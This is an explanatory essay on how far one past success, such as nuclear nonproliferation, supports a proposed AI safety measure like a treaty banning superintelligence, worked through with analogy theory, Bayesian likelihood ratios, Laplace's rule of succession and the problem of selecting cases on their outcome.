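# How much one past success supports a new AI safety measure

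## What it means to argue from one past success

People who propose a new safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI) often defend it by citing an earlier case in which something similar worked. They may cite a treaty such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, a meeting of scientists such as the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, or an inspection body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Engineers argue the same way when they propose a training method for a new AI model because it fixed a fault in an old one. A *precedent* is an earlier case that someone cites as a reason to expect a new measure to work. The earlier case is the *source case*, and the new case to which people want to apply its lesson is the *target case*.

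*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) is a current example. It calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, admits that tension between the United States and China makes agreement difficult. He replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. Nuclear weapons are the source case and superintelligence is the target case.

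Without its particular subject, the argument runs as follows:

1. The target case resembles the source case in certain known respects.
2. The measure succeeded in the source case.
3. Therefore the measure will probably succeed in the target case.

Paul Bartha gives nearly this form for arguments from analogy in general in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), and notes that the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. He also recounts an example from Aristotle, in which a speaker wants to keep Athens from attacking its neighbour Thebes. The speaker recalls that the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, did them harm, concludes that war against neighbours is an evil, and applies that rule to Athens. The last step is deductive, so all the risk lies in generalizing from one war to a rule about wars between neighbours.

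Miotti's argument depends on a similar rule, perhaps that rival powers can agree to hold back a technology when all of them have reason to fear it and inspectors can trace its production. An advocate who argues directly from nuclear weapons to AI never has to state this rule, and few people who saw it stated would accept it based on one case.

### Setting the two cases side by side

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with a column for each case. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, which is about whether people live on the Moon. Earth and the Moon are both spherical, but only Earth has an atmosphere. In the row for humans, the table lists them for Earth and has a question mark for the Moon.

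The usual names for the rows go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) called the resemblances between two objects the *positive analogy* and the differences the *negative analogy*. He also separated the known resemblances and differences from those we would find with complete knowledge. Later writers added the term *neutral analogy* for features of the source case that the target case is not yet known to have or lack.

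Suppose a country once set up an office to which chemical plants reported near misses (events that almost became accidents) in confidence. Serious accidents fell by half over the next ten years. A minister now proposes a similar office for AI companies and expects a similar result.

| Feature | Chemical plants (source case) | AI companies (target case) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large firms run the riskiest operations | Yes | Yes | Positive |
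| Firms fear lawsuits if they admit a mistake | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Most firms have their head office in the capital | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Engineers can usually trace a near miss to a faulty part or step | Yes | No | Negative |
| Firms use similar equipment, so one firm's repair suits the others | Yes | Not known | Neutral |
| Confidential reporting halved serious accidents | Yes | ? | The point at issue |

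The table has three resemblances and one difference, and a reader who simply counted rows would think well of the minister's proposal.

Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bartha considers a rule under which support for the conclusion rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. He rejects it because it supports absurd arguments. For example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too. Similarities and differences also have no common unit. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, asks how anyone could weigh a shared colour against a difference in size.

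Hesse answered by reading the table down as well as across. She called the comparisons between the two columns *horizontal relations* and the connections between features within one column *vertical relations*. She held that the vertical relations must be causal, meaning that the known resemblances have to bear on whether the further feature appears.

The chemical plants' column, read from top to bottom, might explain the success this way. Firms that feared lawsuits had kept quiet about near misses, and confidentiality persuaded them to report. Engineers traced each report to a part or a step. The office sent the repair to every plant that used the same equipment, and accidents fell. The location of the head offices is not part of this explanation, so the minister could delete that row without weakening the argument. The repairs, however, depended on tracing the faults. If engineers cannot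 do that for AI systems, the new office will collect reports that nobody can act on, and that one difference outweighs all three resemblances.

A closer resemblance can even weaken an argument. Bartha gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars too. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the lakes give less reason to expect life on Mars now than on Mars then.

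Some philosophers think Hesse required too much. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and in 1749 he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, just as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, yet Bartha considers the argument plausible. Bartha's own test therefore has two looser conditions. First, the shared features must have a clear connection to the result in the source case, whether causal, statistical or mathematical. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to block it.

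Pietsch separates analogies that help scientists build concepts from analogies that support a prediction or an intervention, such as the inference from a drug's effect in mice to its effect in people. He argues that a strategy for intervening needs a direct causal relationship, because a mere correlation doesn't ensure that changing one thing will change the other. Treaties, inspection regimes and training methods are interventions in this sense, so analogies used to support them should meet this stricter standard.

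### Three claims in one argument

Anyone who argues from a precedent in these causal terms makes three claims at once:

- the outcome in the source case was good;
- the measure caused that outcome;
- the same cause would act in the target case.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and Miotti's argument has a different amount for each. The claim that the outcome was good is the easiest to grant, since no nuclear weapon has been detonated in conflict since 1945. But nonproliferation agreements aim to limit how many states have nuclear weapons, and Miotti's evidence is about whether anyone has used them. A treaty could fail to stop more states from getting the weapons even if no one used them.

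It is much less certain that the agreements caused the outcome. Nuclear-armed states may have refrained from using their weapons because they feared retaliation. The origins of the agreements are also disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* dismisses as too simple the popular account that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of these weapons.

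Miotti gives the most support to the claim that the same cause would act on AI. He argues that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and satellites can see the data centres. Inspection depends on these resemblances. Miotti also warns that they may not last, because better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring infeasible within a few years.

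Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for a similar treaty and lists several other differences that bear on this claim. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI, and the world does not yet see AI as dangerous in the way it sees nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One difference helps the case for a treaty. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its makers along with everyone else. States that believed this would have less reason to cheat.

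Because the argument needs all three claims, their uncertainties multiply:

P(all three hold) = P(good outcome) × P(measure caused it, given a good outcome) × P(same cause would act, given both)

Someone who is fairly confident in each step might put each of the three factors at 0.8. The chance that the precedent holds at every step is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, or about even. This differs from the chance that the new measure will work, since a measure may succeed for reasons unrelated to the precedent.

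### How much the conclusion asserts

The more an advocate wants to conclude from a precedent, the better the evidence has to be. David Hume expected one egg to taste like another. Keynes observed that Hume's argument would have been weaker if he had also expected every egg to give the same nourishment. People cite precedents for AI measures to support three conclusions, each asserting more than the one before.

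The most modest claim that one past success can support is that the measure is possible. A single case supports this well, because whatever has happened once can happen. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says he cites arms control treaties only to show that similar things exist, not to suggest that a treaty on AI will be easy.

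A stronger conclusion is that the measure deserves investigation. Bartha calls this *prima facie* plausibility, which means there are enough grounds to take an idea seriously, without having to quantify them. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might relieve pain too. The resemblance justified further tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people, which established that the drug worked.

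The strongest conclusion is that the measure will probably work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement on superintelligence comes close to saying this. It concedes that the technology is unprecedented but says the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem" and gives nuclear nonproliferation as the earlier example. To support this conclusion, an advocate has to establish all three claims in the previous section, and the existence of a treaty doesn't establish any of them.

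Speakers move between these conclusions easily, sometimes without noticing. Scher told his audience not to hear the precedents as reassurance, then moments later added, "We know how to do this, we know how to do arms control." A listener could fairly come away with the strong conclusion, though Scher's considered position is the modest one.

### A common practice in AI governance

Arguments of this kind are routine in proposals for governing AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses relevant precedent for every article.

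Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University has made the most systematic survey of one family of precedents. Hatz ran keyword searches in Scopus and Web of Science, in a preprint archive and on the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers that draw on nuclear history to derive lessons for AI. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendation, along with those that only wanted existing law to cover particular uses of AI such as weapons. Forty-three works remained. They fall into four problem areas:

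- the early development of a powerful technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed post-war plans for international control;
- international security and strategy, including arms races, deterrence and control over scarce inputs such as advanced chips;
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is a frequent model and verification the main difficulty;
- domestic safety regulation, where researchers borrow from the nuclear power industry's rules on risk management, liability and incident reporting.

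Hatz looked only for works that use the nuclear comparison, so her total does not measure what share of all AI governance research relies on it. It does show that these works form a literature of their own.

Hatz's central finding is that many researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons do not need the two to be closely alike, although critics often object that they are too different for the comparison to be useful. Some researchers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, so Boudreaux and colleagues advise against AI proposals that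 rivals would see the same way. Nuclear history also widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear activity under an international monopoly.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the expectation that a measure will work on AI because it worked on nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity between the two cases.

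Julia Morse addressed that harder use of history in a talk at Oxford on 30 April 2025, while a visiting fellow at the university's AI Governance Initiative. According to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025), historical analogies give policymakers an easy template for imagining how to govern AI. This is risky because each existing body grew out of its own political opportunities and constraints, many of which fit AI badly. Morse promised a framework for deciding if, when and how to borrow. Her concern is with the vertical relations in Hesse's table, because a charter is easy to copy but the political conditions that made it effective may be missing.

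Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed admit a further difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early attempts at international control of nuclear weapons, note that they have a sample of one (the "n=1 problem") and that the historical record may be biased. Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun the 1940s without a particular decision and see what changes.

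Keynes argued that extra instances are valuable because they differ from one another, and each difference helps to rule out a feature that only happened to be present. Nuclear weapons give us only one case, in which the treaties, the fear of retaliation, the memory of Hiroshima and the traceable factories were all present, so we cannot tell from that case alone which of them held states back. Keynes did allow that one or two experiments can settle a great deal for a scientist who already knows which circumstances matter, but students of nuclear diplomacy have far less of that knowledge.

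## How far one success should change a belief

We cannot tell from a single case which of the causes present in it produced the result, but the case can still change how strongly we believe that a measure works. We can calculate the size of that change with Bayes' rule.

Take the office from the earlier example, which collected confidential reports of near misses at chemical plants. Let W be the claim that the office worked, meaning that it really did lower the number of serious accidents, and let N be the claim that it did nothing. Let S be the success, the halving of serious accidents over ten years. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each claim after the success:

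P(W given S) = P(W) × P(S given W) / P(S)

P(N given S) = P(N) × P(S given N) / P(S)

Nobody knows P(S), the overall chance of such a success, but it disappears when we divide the top line by the bottom one:

P(W given S) / P(N given S) = [P(W) / P(N)] × [P(S given W) / P(S given N)]

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The left side is therefore the odds that the office worked, given the success, and P(W) / P(N) is the odds we gave it beforehand. The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed success if the measure works divided by its probability if the measure does nothing. Doctors judge medical tests by the same ratio. *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for a test this ratio equals the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

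Suppose the minister gave the office a 20% chance of working before anyone tried it. This starting probability is the *prior*, and it equals odds of 1 to 4. If accidents had an 80% chance of halving with a working office and a 20% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the minister should now give a 50% chance that the office worked.

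Now suppose the accident figures are the same, but the plants were replacing their oldest equipment in those ten years, so accidents had a 0.6 chance of halving anyway. The ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, the odds rise only to 1 to 3, and the minister should be 25% confident.

The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / P(S given N), because no probability exceeds 1. If accidents had a 0.6 chance of halving anyway, the ratio is at most 1.67, and a prior of 20% can rise to only about 29%, however effective the office was. An advocate who wants a precedent to count as strong evidence has to show that the good outcome was unlikely without the measure.

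A success is some evidence for a measure if it is even slightly more probable when the measure works than when it doesn't. Saying that evidence supports a claim usually means only that it makes the claim more probable. A success that raises the minister's confidence that the office works from 20% to 25% supports the office, but the office still probably did nothing. Raising that confidence from 20% to 90% would take three independent successes that are each 4 times as probable if the office works, or thirteen that are each 1.33 times as probable.

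The prior matters just as much. With a ratio of 4, a sceptic who started at 5% ends at 17%, and an enthusiast who started at 50% ends at 80%. A reasonable source for a prior is the *base rate*, the share of all comparable attempts that succeeded. Any prior has to leave out the precedent itself, or the same success counts twice.

Experimenters can often settle the likelihoods in advance, because they know how frequently a result occurs when a hypothesis is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem, any remaining disagreement then comes from their different prior beliefs. People who argue about a treaty can rarely settle the likelihoods this way, so they can disagree about what would have happened without the treaty as well as about the prior.

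### Carrying the result to the new case

The minister's estimates so far apply only to chemical plants. The simplest way to extend them to AI companies is to multiply each by the chance of *transfer*, meaning the chance that the measure has the same effect in the target case as it had in the source case. If that chance is 0.4, the 50% becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and the 25% becomes 10%.

This multiplication leaves out the possibility that an office which did nothing for chemical plants would work for AI companies. The full calculation adds a term for it:

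P(works for AI) = P(worked for plants) × P(works for AI, given that it worked for plants) + P(did nothing for plants) × P(works for AI, given that it did nothing for plants)

If the minister puts the last of these probabilities at 0.1, the AI office's chance of working is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. Before the success, the same formula gives 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%. The success raised belief in the chemical office by 30 percentage points and belief in the AI office by only 9. The 9 points are the 30 points multiplied by the gap between 0.4 and 0.1. If the AI office were just as likely to work whether or not the chemical one had, the gap would be zero and the precedent would be irrelevant.

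The calculation also assumes that an office either works or doesn't, although it might prevent one accident in twenty, or make things worse by encouraging plants to rely on paperwork. It also assumes that nobody searched through many cases to find a favourable one. A success found that way is weaker evidence.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Instead of asking whether a measure works, we can suppose that it has some chance p of succeeding each time someone tries it, and ask what one success tells us about p. Pierre-Simon Laplace answered this in the eighteenth century with what we now call the *rule of succession*. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces its history and gives the formula. After r successes in m trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

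(r + 1) / (m + 2)

Laplace assumed that before any trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The average value of p is then 1/2. After one success, each value of p is weighted in proportion to p, because a measure that succeeds 80% of the time was twice as likely to produce that success as one that succeeds 40% of the time. The new average is the integral of p² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3, divided by the integral of p over the same range, which is 1/2. So one success raises the expected chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3.

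Many people have found this absurd. Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* (2001) reports that even Keynes, who shared much of Laplace's general outlook, ridiculed the rule's results for very few trials. Franklin suspects that almost any rule would look equally ridiculous with so few. For safety measures, the rule is a problem even before the first trial, because it gives each untested measure a 1/2 chance of success. Someone who invents ten measures should therefore expect five to succeed.

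Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. His critics rarely quoted his next sentence, which says the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. As Zabell reads him, the calculation covers only what follows from the repetition of events alone. Similarly, an engineer who can see how a new valve stops a leak may, after one success, be far more than 2/3 confident that the valve will work again, because her confidence comes mostly from knowing how valves work.

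The rule of succession also requires trials that we are willing to treat as interchangeable. This means that every order of a given number of successes and failures must be equally likely, a condition the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson stated in 1924. Ten similar chemical plants might meet this condition, but a chemical plant and an AI company hardly would, so the rule cannot replace an estimate of transfer.

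An advocate may need more than one further success. If a single failure of a ban on superintelligence could be fatal, the ban has to hold every time. Under Laplace's rule, a measure that has succeeded once has a 2/11 chance, or 18%, of succeeding in all nine of its next trials. The claim that it will never fail has zero probability, however many times it succeeds, because, as Zabell explains, a uniform prior gives zero probability to p being exactly 1.

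The remedy is to reserve some probability for "always works" from the start. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a version by the biologist Haldane that does this. If we reserve 10% for "always works" and spread the rest evenly, one success raises the 10% to 18%, and ten successes raise it to 55%.

### How much similar measures vary

A uniform prior is one member of a family called Beta distributions, which describe beliefs about an unknown chance p. Beta(a, b) gives each value of p a weight proportional to

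p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

and its average is a / (a + b). A success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 1 to b. After r successes in m trials, the expected chance of success is therefore

(a + r) / (a + b + m)

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, and it reduces the formula to Laplace's rule. Beta(1, 9) may be more realistic for a novel safety measure, since it starts at a 10% chance of success. Beta(10, 90) also starts at 10%, but one success raises it only to about 11%, compared with about 18% for Beta(1, 9).

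| Prior | Expected chance of success at the start | After one success | Spread of p at the start (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 29 points |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% | 9 points |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 11% | 3 points |

The last column explains the difference. Under Beta(1, 9), success rates vary widely between measures of this kind. Most measures rarely succeed, but about one in seven succeeds more than 20% of the time, and a success suggests we may have found one of these. Under Beta(10, 90), nearly all such measures succeed about 10% of the time, so a success is mostly luck. For any prior, one success raises the average of p by the variance of p (the square of its standard deviation) divided by the original average.

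We cannot tell from one case which of the two priors is right, because both gave the success a 10% chance, making the likelihood ratio between them exactly 1. Two successes in two trials of the same measure would favor one prior over the other, but only by a ratio of 1.67. To learn how much measures of the same kind vary, we need the records of several measures, each tried more than once.

The two priors differ in what Keynes called *weight*, the amount of evidence behind a probability. Franklin illustrates the idea with two coins that look symmetrical, one of which has also come up heads in about 500 of 1,000 throws. Each has a 1/2 chance of heads on the next throw, but a few surprising throws should change our mind only about the untested coin.

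Johnson's later work supports the same conclusion from a more abstract starting point. In 1932 he derived a rule for trials with two possible outcomes. After r successes in m trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (r + k) / (m + 2k), where k can be any positive number. Laplace's rule is the case k = 1. With k = 10, a single success raises the chance from 50% to 52%, and with k = 0.1 it raises it to 92%. The derivation doesn't determine k, so anyone who says how much one success proves has already assumed how much the success rates of such measures vary.

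### Quiet years and rare disasters

Chemical plants have accidents every year, so an office that prevents them soon lowers the accident figures. A rare disaster would not happen in most years even without a measure against it, so it takes much longer to see whether such a measure works.

Suppose the disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year without protection. A quiet year is certain if the measure is perfect and has a 98% chance if it is useless. One quiet year therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, for a perfect measure over a useless one. If the years are independent, the ratios multiply, so n quiet years give a ratio of (1 / 0.98)^n. It takes about 150 quiet years to reach a ratio of 20.

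Because few measures are perfect, the table also shows one that halves the risk to 1% a year. Each quiet year under that measure has a ratio of only 0.99 / 0.98. Both columns of beliefs start from a 20% prior.

| Quiet years | Ratio for a perfect measure | Belief in it | Ratio for one that halves the risk | Belief in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 20% | 1.01 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 23% | 1.11 | 22% |
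| 50 | 2.75 | 41% | 1.66 | 29% |
| 150 | 20.7 | 84% | 4.6 | 53% |

A single disaster, by contrast, refutes the perfect measure outright, though it only halves the odds on the one that halves the risk.

People still treat a record without failures as proof of safety. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a proponent called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure. An opponent answered that the risk might be very small but could never be zero.

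Drug regulators have a standard way to estimate how large a risk could be when no harm has been seen. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, describes the *rule of three*. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. At that risk, there would be roughly a 5% chance that all n patients escaped the side effect. By the same rule, 150 quiet years put the upper limit at 3/150, or 2% a year. The approximation is poor for small n, but an exact calculation for ten quiet years gives an upper limit of 26% a year.

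Researchers disagree about what the absence of a third world war shows. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, the threshold for the deadliest quarter. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, an apparent improvement.

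Clauset then simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. He kept the real starting dates and drew the size of each war at random from the sizes on record. In 62% of these histories, some stretch was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. This figure includes stretches anywhere in the 180 years. A stretch in exactly the years after 1940 is less likely, so the figure does not by itself give a likelihood ratio for a measure that began in the 1940s, such as the founding of the United Nations.

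In his other test, Clauset projects forward from 2003 and finds that the post-war pace would have to continue for about 100 more years before the pattern stood out clearly from chance. He concludes that the underlying risk of war may have changed, but that any change cannot have been dramatic.

The largest wars are rarer still. Clauset's model produces one as deadly as the Second World War about every 161 years. At that rate, a perfect measure against such wars would need about 480 years without one to reach a ratio of 20. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years and concludes that seventy years of peace is little evidence about the chance of another world war. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) quotes an earlier writer who thought wars were becoming less frequent because his country had been at peace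 for nearly forty years, although a new war had already begun when he wrote.

The rule of succession is awkward to apply to quiet periods because someone has to choose how long a trial lasts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before seeing any data, she gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and he gave it 1/11.

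Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the time. After T years without the event, the chance of t more years without it is

1 / (1 + t/T)

Ten years without the event then give a 50% chance of ten more. But if we know that the yearly risk is near 2%, the true chance is 82%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, performs poorly when the event is known to be rare and the record is short. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes taking the starting risk from a comparable class of events. For nuclear war, the starting risk might be based on how often all-out war has broken out between the two most powerful countries.

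### When the inputs are guesses

Every number in these examples is a guess. Nobody has measured, for instance, the chance that accidents would have halved without the office. Critics may fairly object that arithmetic makes guesses look like knowledge, an objection older than any dispute about AI. Franklin describes how philosophers came to reject objective priors because different symmetries give different answers. If an urn may contain white, red and blue balls, the chance of drawing white could be 1/3 if we treat the three colours as equally likely, or 1/2 if we treat white and not white as equally likely.

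Franklin replies that people who disagree about a prior usually know different things, so they can discuss what they know. He adds that doing without priors is hardest when there are few cases, because there is no long run of results to consult.

Once an advocate has written the guesses down, anyone can also change them one at a time to see which one the conclusion depends on most. Suppose the prior is 20%, the chance of success is 0.8 if the measure works and 0.4 if it doesn't, and the chance of transfer is 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 2, so belief that the measure worked in the source case rises to 33%. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 13% for the target case. The table shows how this result changes when each guess is varied and the others are held fixed.

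| Guess | Range | Resulting chance for the target case |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that the measure works in the source case | 10% to 30% | 7% to 18% |
| Chance of success if the measure works | 0.7 to 0.9 | 12% to 14% |
| Chance of success if it does nothing | 0.6 to 0.2 | 10% to 20% |
| Chance of transfer | 0.2 to 0.6 | 7% to 20% |

How reliably a working measure succeeds barely affects the answer, so people who disagree about it would do better to investigate the chance of transfer, or what would have happened without the measure. Even if all four guesses take their most favourable values, the result is only 40%. Someone who accepts these ranges can therefore reject the claim that the precedent makes success probable, without settling on an exact number.

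The exercise does not correct for ranges that are wrong. It also includes only the explanations that someone thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and the exercise cannot show whether the evidence undermines a competitor that nobody listed.

### Acting on a low probability

A measure may be worth adopting even if it will probably fail. Let p be the chance that it works, B the loss it would prevent if it did, and C its cost. On average, adopting it pays when

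p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B

If the AI reporting office costs 1 million a year and would prevent 20 million in yearly losses if it works, it is worth having at any p above 5%, so the minister's 20% is more than enough. If it costs 10 million a year, p has to exceed 50%, and 20% is too low. Two ministers who agree about the evidence can therefore reach opposite decisions because they expect different costs.

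The difference between belief and decision is especially large for rare disasters. With a 2% yearly risk, a government that waited for a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a perfect measure would wait about 150 years. Without the measure, it would have a 95% chance of suffering at least one disaster in that time. The government has to decide on other grounds, such as how the measure is supposed to work and what it costs.

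Franklin cites an old example of acting on very little evidence from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. The rabbis considered a mother whose sons had died after circumcision. One held that after two deaths she must not circumcise a third son. Another, Shimon ben Gamaliel, allowed the third but forbade the fourth. When three sisters had each lost a son this way, he told the fourth sister not to circumcise hers. Two or three deaths prove little, but a child's life was at stake and the precaution was to leave him uncircumcised. The rabbis also considered the cause of death when they discussed whether a man should marry a woman who had been widowed twice. They thought he could ignore deaths from obvious accidents, such as a fall from a palm tree.

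High stakes do not justify every precaution, because a measure can also do harm. If q is the chance that it backfires and H the loss it would then cause, the test becomes

p × B > C + q × H

Suppose that a ban on superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe but might also cause the same catastrophe by driving the work into secret laboratories. The benefit B and the harm H are then equally enormous, so the cost of the ban hardly matters. The decision depends on whether p, the probability that the ban prevents the catastrophe, is larger than q, the probability that it causes it. A precedent helps us decide only if it is evidence about both p and q.

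A minister who sets up the office because it has a 20% chance of working should also plan for the 80% chance that it won't. She would be unwise to close another safety programme to pay for it, or to let companies take greater risks because the office exists.

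## How the choice of case changes what it shows

When we calculate the likelihood ratio for a past success, we assume that we would have heard about the case even if it had failed. But advocates usually look for an example in which something like their measure worked, so they know how a case ended before they choose it. Choosing cases for study because of how they turned out is called *selecting on the outcome*. Political scientists call it "selection on the dependent variable", where the dependent variable is the outcome they want to explain.

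Suppose a researcher studies the five countries whose chemical plants became much safer and finds that all five had a confidential reporting office. She concludes that the offices made the plants safer, but she has not looked at fifteen other countries that saw no improvement. If none of the fifteen had an office, her conclusion looks good, because only the countries with an office improved. If all fifteen had one, only five of the twenty countries with an office improved, and having an office cannot explain why those five did better than the rest. She cannot find out which is true by studying her five cases more closely, because they are the same either way.

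### Labour repression and economic growth

The best-known demonstration of this problem is Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, which examined a popular explanation for the rapid economic growth of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five countries, governments controlled the unions and suppressed most protest by workers during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they offered plausible reasons. Some argued that a controlled workforce attracts foreign investors, and others that exporters need skilled workers who are cheap and disciplined.

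Geddes wanted to know whether slow-growing countries repressed labour too. No standard measure of repression existed, so she built one from the US State Department's reports on human rights and gave each country a score from 1 to 4:

- 1: unions organize freely, and strikes are legal and fairly common (India, Jamaica, Venezuela);
- 2: unions are free, but strikes are rare or restricted, or violence limits what workers can do (Colombia, Zimbabwe, Malaysia);
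- 3: unions have ties to the government or ruling party that constrain them, and the state regulates strikes heavily (South Korea, Brazil, Pakistan);
- 4: unions are illegal or wholly under government control, strikes hardly ever happen, or violence against workers is very severe (Syria, Benin, Chile from 1973 to 1979).

She compared these scores with World Bank figures for growth in national product per person from 1960 to 1982. Her sample was Taiwan and every developing country for which the World Bank had data, apart from four groups. She left out communist countries because the theory was about capitalist and mixed economies. She also left out rich oil exporters, countries with long civil wars and countries with fewer than a million people, because these features could strongly affect growth for reasons unrelated to the theory.

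The fit between repression and growth depended on which countries she compared. Statisticians measure fit with r² (r squared), the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Countries compared | r² between labour repression and growth |
|---|---|
| Seven East Asian countries | 0.56 |
| All developing countries in the sample | 0.07 |
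| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

An East Asia specialist would see a strong relationship between labour repression and economic growth. Across the developing world, that relationship disappeared, and the fitted line sloped slightly downwards. Geddes found that slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones.

Choosing countries from East Asia had much the same effect as choosing them for their high growth rates, though nobody had chosen them for that reason. Growth averaged 5.2% a year in East Asia over the period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America, 1.4% in South Asia and 1.0% in Africa. An advocate who takes all her precedents from commercial aviation because she knows it well makes a similar choice, since the industry is famous for its safety.

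Geddes did not claim to have shown that repression has no effect on growth. A comparison of two variables can miss a relationship that would appear after controlling for others. Among the more advanced countries, moderate repression might also help growth while extreme repression hurts it. But this pattern faded when she added a few more countries, so she thought it more likely that Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea were unusual for some other reason.

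### Which failures belong in the comparison

Checking the failures requires deciding which failures count. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed that selecting cases by their outcome is a common and serious problem, but doubted that Geddes's data on growth were an example.

They pointed out that keeping only the cases with high outcomes should usually make a cause look weaker. In an illustration with invented data, a score for government performance rises by 0.77 points for each extra point of civic engagement, but by only 0.18 among governments that score 120 or more for performance. A government with little civic engagement reaches this top group only if something else has raised its performance, which hides the effect of civic engagement. Geddes found the reverse, with a strong relationship among fast growers and almost none in the wider group.

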